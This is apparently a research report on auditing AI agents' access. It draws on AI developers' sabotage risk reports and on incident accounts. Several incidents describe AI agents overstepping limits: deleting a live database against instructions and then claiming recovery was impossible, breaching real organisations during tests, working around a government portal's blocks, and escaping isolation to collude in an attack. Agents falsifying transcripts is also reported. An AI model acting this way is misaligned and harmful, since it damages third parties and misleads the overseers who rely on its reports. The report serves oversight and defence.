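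The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,000. Payment tools therefore don't seem to have become a larger share of the total, although comparing a count of servers with a count of tools is only a rough check. The absolute number probably matters more to a regulator than the share. Stein also found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency.

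The Bank can't tell from these figures how much money agents control. Each of the 1,578 servers might serve nobody, or thousands of agents with $5 limits, or one agent with access to a company's whole account. Stein suggests starting with the count for exploratory questions, then following up with interviews, surveys and usage data. A fuller system for finance could track what share of all transactions agents make, whether agents' transactions are concentrated in particular markets or hours, and how closely agents' behaviour is correlated.

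The correlation matters because of what researchers call an agent bank run, in which many agents withdraw their users' money at the same time. Each withdrawal could be within its agent's limits. To know when this becomes dangerous, regulators would need to model how much simultaneous withdrawal the banks could survive. Stein leaves such thresholds to future work.

### Access in Anthropic's risk reports

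A developer can see much more about the access its models have inside the company than a public registry shows. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe an early attempt to assess sabotage risk. They wrote it as practice for the assessments that company policy would require for more capable models, and at the time they knew of no complete example from another leading developer.

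The pilot mainly covers Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. It defines sabotage as a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization" using them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. This definition already includes much of the opportunity to cause harm, so most of the argument is about whether a model with powerful access would misuse it and whether it could succeed.

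Both reports list pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. For each pathway, Anthropic gives reasons for thinking the risk is low and rates them as strong, moderate or weak. Some of these reasons concern the model's abilities or tendencies, and others concern what it can reach or how much people rely on it. The reasons based on access became weaker between the two reports:

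| Reason for thinking the risk is low | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments give the model restricted affordances | Strong | Moderate |
| Other AI developers make limited use of it | Moderate | Weak |
| Safety research doesn't depend heavily on it | Moderate | Weak |
| Special security protects the model's weights | Moderate | Weak |

The ratings are judgements, so a lower one may reflect a change of mind as well as a change in access. For safety research, though, Anthropic (2025) had predicted that human involvement would become a weaker limit on harm as researchers automated more of their work. The pilot estimated that a model deliberately working badly could at most roughly triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, and the later report raised that to quadruple. Both reports set a limit because people still took part in every critical piece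 of research and reviewed the work.

The change for other AI developers is easier to explain. In the pilot, Anthropic expected its competitors to use Claude mostly for testing or small, casual jobs. By February, it expected major technology companies, including some other frontier model developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially. The remaining reassurance came largely from Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic acknowledged that customers' privacy limits its ability to enforce this rule.

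The argument about governments also depends on how good people think AI is. Anthropic expects governments to restrict their use of Claude partly because AI models aren't known for being very reliable. If the models become more capable and officials notice, this protection will weaken. That is another reason not to multiply separate estimates of capability and access.

The pilot's summary table lists limited use or affordances as a moderate or strong reason for three of its nine pathways. The later table does so for only one of eight, the pathway through governments. Both tables list a lack of harmful propensity as a moderate or strong reason for every pathway. Capability limits also support the argument, often indirectly. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, so a complicated plan would probably fail visibly.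 This argument can't last long either, because developers are trying to make their models more reliable.

In one of the pilot's pathways, Opus 4 could have leaked internal documents by posting them on the open internet, which would take little skill. Most of Anthropic's technical employees could collect a lot of sensitive information, and the agents they used had similar access. Only access to customer data was strictly limited. Anthropic concluded that leaks were the least well mitigated of the nine pathways, but also the furthest removed from catastrophe. The February report's eight pathways don't include leaks.

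The argument about leaks relied mostly on propensity, because limits on access and ability did little to support it. Anthropic ran a small test in which Opus 4 discovered apparent wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. If the runs were independent, zero leaks in 110 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, because some scenarios were fairly extreme, but the test can't establish that. Removing the agent's access to the documents would have given a firmer answer, but it would also have made the agent less useful.

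Some of the claims about access also lacked a direct test. Anthropic thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could copy out model weights without being stopped, but it had no direct evaluation of this. In an access audit, the absence of a path from the agent to an outside server would therefore count as an assumption. METR's review carries some weight because METR had access to evidence that the public version leaves out, including the redacted text. According to Bowman and colleagues, METR and an internal team both endorsed the overall assessment of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

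Neither report can provide much information about the access customers give the model. Anthropic notes that customers who build on its models can connect them to any powerful affordances they like, and won't always tell the company or the model what these can do. A low estimate of risk inside Anthropic therefore doesn't apply to the wholesaler's agent.

Anthropic's February report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, which makes some of its assumptions about access easy to check later. One is credible evidence that a major government relies on a language model so heavily that the model could strongly influence important decisions. Another is AI performing any critical safety or security function almost entirely without expert review. Both could happen without a change to the model. An auditor could use similar conditions to decide when to repeat an access audit.

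### The later reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses deployment and usage patterns under "background expectations". The company's next assessment was less reassuring. It appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

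The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and applied the higher rating to February as well. The commentary lists eight main claims behind the new rating, mostly about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether Anthropic would limit the damage. The eight do not include a claim that the models have little access, although the safeguards include controls on access, such as isolated test environments.

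thezvi disputes the claim that the report's list of threats is sufficient, because ruling out eight specific pathways doesn't rule out the ones nobody thought of. A limit on access does cover unimagined plans, but only if the record of access is right. The August report lists a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still under construction, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

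### What deployers record and developers disclose

The companies that deploy agents are better placed to record access, and Singapore has produced two frameworks to help them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, in which an organisation examines an agent's components, its design and the actions it can take, then matches these to risks and technical controls. The people responsible for the agent supply this information, so its accuracy depends largely on what they know and declare. They are asked to count the actions that a system can take by itself, so they could easily omit indirect permissions, such as the wholesaler's route to the payment run.

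In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, testing the agent before deployment, and restricting it to approved services. Testing goes beyond a declaration, but a test of whether an agent does its job properly can miss permissions that the job never uses. A list of approved services also doesn't cover indirect permissions, so an organisation could follow the advice carefully and still approve the invoice-scanning service without learning what it can access.

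Surveys of deployers give some idea of how much freedom agents have in practice. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This is reassuring about harms that require long, complicated plans, but less so about harms that require only access, since an agent can change a supplier's bank details in one step.

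Developers also publish little information about their agents. The first AI Agent Index, an academic survey, documented 67 deployed agents, about three-quarters of which specialised in software engineering or computer use. Stein uses the index mainly as evidence of what agents are for. The 2025 edition covered 30 prominent agents in more detail, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Even a complete entry would describe the access a product can have, so the wholesaler would still need to find out what access its own copy has.

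## Incidents in which recorded and actual access differed

Incidents are a useful test of an access audit because they prove that an agent could do what it did. For each incident, an assessor can compare the access people believed the agent had with the access it turned out to have, and then ask whether an audit would have found the difference.

### Access that people had knowingly granted

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database of records on more than a thousand executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Lemkin restored the database, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

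Lemkin knew that the agent could change the database, because the agent had built the application that used it. The recorded and actual access were therefore the same. An auditor would have listed deletion as a confirmed opportunity despite the instruction. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, so that the agent can't access live data.

Also in 2025, OpenAI's Operator spent about $31 of a journalist's money, including delivery, on a dozen eggs without his consent. He had let the agent use his grocery service account, so an audit would have listed purchases as possible here too. It would also have put the possible spending above $31, since the agent could have spent whatever the shop and the card issuer allowed.

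### A test environment with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and its testing partner, Irregular, believed that the test machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

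The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic noticed the difference between recorded and actual access on 23 July, when it began to review old test records. The difference therefore went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, or longer if the connection was open before an agent first used it.

An audit would probably have found the open connection, but only if it included a probe. The documentation recorded no internet access, and the staff would have told an auditor the same. Trying to open a harmless web page from inside each test machine would have shown within seconds whether it had access. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet connection among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

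The mistake also affected how the agents behaved. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it wasn't. An unreleased research model stopped once it decided that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents, which weren't a controlled comparison. Still, the incidents suggest that a wrong record of an agent's access can make the agent more inclined to do harm, as well as hide its opportunity to do harm. A firm could make the same mistake by telling its agent that the real accounts are a test copy.

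One run also shows a problem with the budget limit in the working definition of opportunity. Mythos 5 had no money to pay for a service it needed. It tried several ways of getting some, failed, and then found a free alternative. An auditor would have been wrong to rule out that route because the agent's budget was zero.

OpenAI has reported a similar mistake, in which a misconfigured environment for outside testing let its models reach the public internet.

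### Agents that got out of their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, believing it had isolated them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents were exchanging messages. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had got past the controls on their environment, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

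According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team saw instances of it before the end of that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing. The people leading that response didn't know that agents had been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI investigated the agents' activity only after another alert on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

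Somebody at OpenAI therefore had evidence of the error about seven weeks before the company corrected the record. An audit in early May would have recorded the agents as isolated, and a simple probe would have appeared to confirm this. An audit in June could have caught the problem if the auditor had heard from the team that saw the unexpected internet access. A company that repeats its audit after every change to an agent's tools, permissions or model should also repeat it whenever somebody sees an agent do something the record rules out.

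The auditor would also have had to assess the agents as a group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. An audit of a single agent would have set the limit on skill too low and missed the combined work of hundreds of others.

### The Medicare portal

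On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, this began as routine access to statistics that researchers commonly use. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks and reached files that weren't public.

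OpenAI had expected the agent to look up published figures. The agent actually had access to a list of files and to parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it could create a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported this in an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August and its email to the agency to 10 September. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach and 30 passed after. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost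 36 hours later, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia had not detected the breach itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that an investigation would look into why.

An auditor could not have named this portal in advance. The auditor should have marked the reach of the agent's unrestricted browser as unknown. That would have been correct, but OpenAI still wouldn't have known where to look. A list of approved sites might not have helped either, because the portal was an obvious source for the agent's research and could easily have been on the list.

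Services Australia was in a better position to find the weakness. Its staff began checking OpenAI's claim on 14 September and confirmed it the next day, so a security test of the portal might have found the problem before any agent reached it. OpenAI's auditor would have needed the agency's permission to run one.

### What 122 runs with internet access measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, so its record of their access was accurate. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the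 code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 8% is the share of runs in which agents used the opportunity. Agents in the other 112 runs had it too, since they also had open internet access and could have tried to contact the same people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. AISI didn't give Mythos 5 wider internet access than the others, so the differences between models come from skill and propensity, or from chance.

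The task probably also affected the rate. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. OpenAI found a similar pattern before the attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An 8% rate on a difficult hacking challenge is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would use the same connection while following up on unpaid invoices.

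The runs weren't independent, either. One agent left accounts and files on a public site, and later agents found and used them. An early run could therefore give later agents more opportunities, and an auditor who examined the environment only once, before the first run, would miss this.

An audit would have shown that the internet access was excessive, because the agents needed it only to download tools. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

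### Which failures an audit can find

These incidents involve three classes of failure:

- *Excessive grants* give an agent access that its task doesn't require, or that nobody has adequately restricted. Replit's agent, Operator and AISI's agents all had access of this kind.
- *Mistaken records* describe access that differs from what the agent really has. The misconfigured tests at Anthropic and OpenAI belong here, as does the Drift theft for any customer who didn't know what Drift's tokens could open.
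- *Self-created access* comes from the agent's own actions, without anyone granting it or leaving it open by mistake. OpenAI's agents created such access at Hugging Face and on the Medicare portal.

Excessive grants are the easiest for an audit to find, because they appear in the configuration or in the accounts' real permissions. For example, it was clear without an investigation that Replit's agent could delete a database. The difficulty is getting someone to act on the finding, particularly if the access is convenient. Mistaken records are harder to find because an auditor who relies on documents and interviews will copy the mistake into the audit, though probes can correct it.

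An audit that compares recorded permissions with actual ones can't detect access that the agent later creates for itself. The two may match on the day of the audit, and the agent may still get past its limits a week later. This is a practical example of the objection that capability creates access. A probe doesn't solve the problem, because it tests only the routes the auditor thought of, and only as skillfully as the auditor can.

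An auditor can still partly prepare for an isolation failure that nobody can predict. An auditor who assumes that the agent has the skill of a professional intruder has to allow for such a failure, and can do so by removing the barrier from the access graph and recalculating what the agent could reach. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems. An auditor couldn't have predicted the flaws that the agents exploited, but could have counted the secrets behind the barrier and asked why so many were there. Removing only one barrier at a time would probably still underestimate what the agents could reach, because they combined several flaws.

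The classes can also overlap. The Medicare agent created its own access to the non-public files, but it could attempt this only because somebody had given it a browser.

### How long it took to notice

The intervals below start with the first known use of the access, except at AISI, where they start with the first unsanctioned action. All of them end when the organisation running the agents recognised that something was wrong and began to deal with it.

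| Case | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23 July | 84–113 days |
| OpenAI's isolated agents | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The end date for OpenAI's isolated agents is debatable because some staff had seen the problem in May and repairs in early July fixed part of it.

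The wholesaler's auditor assumed that suppliers would notice a diverted payment run within about a week. That may be reasonable for missing money, because an unpaid supplier will complain, but it is too optimistic for confidential records, which someone can copy without the owner missing anything. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models accessed had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic hadn't yet managed to contact the third. An auditor should probably assume that a leak of the 400 suppliers' bank details that the wholesaler's agent can read would go unnoticed for months.

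Two of these intervals ended because of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed it. Without the attack, both problems might have lasted much longer.

### Whether published incidents are a biased sample

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and someone decides to disclose it. The published cases are therefore a biased sample and can't show how common each class of failure is.

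Some incidents also become public without the company disclosing them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity had stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which the researchers took as evidence that employees had known about it. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

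Even when an incident is disclosed, the disclosure may be incomplete. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, excluded the later breach of its own infrastructure, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

AI companies currently decide what to publish about such incidents, and mandatory reporting would reduce this bias. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech news report from Computertrends, describes Australian plans to make AI companies report such incidents immediately.

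The bias probably makes the detection times look too short, because nobody has yet found the incidents that take longest to detect. It also overrepresents AI developers and government testers, who run difficult hacking tests with safeguards off and have security teams to examine the results. The purchase of a dozen eggs became news because the customer was a journalist. Ordinary firms may have many more unpublished cases of excessive grants and mistaken records than this sample suggests.

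The audit method can be tested without a representative sample of incidents. A single case in which an agent created its own access shows that agents can sometimes do more than an accurate record lists. Anthropic's case shows that documents and interviews can both be wrong about a connection that a simple probe would have found, even if such mistakes are rare.

Estimating how often these failures happen would require complete sets of runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be compared directly with AISI's 8%, because all of AISI's runs had open access and Anthropic's published figures don't include how many of its runs did.

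A firm can check its own agent in the same way, by searching past activity for anything the access record rules out. Where possible, it should use the bank's and email provider's logs as well as the agent's own. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.
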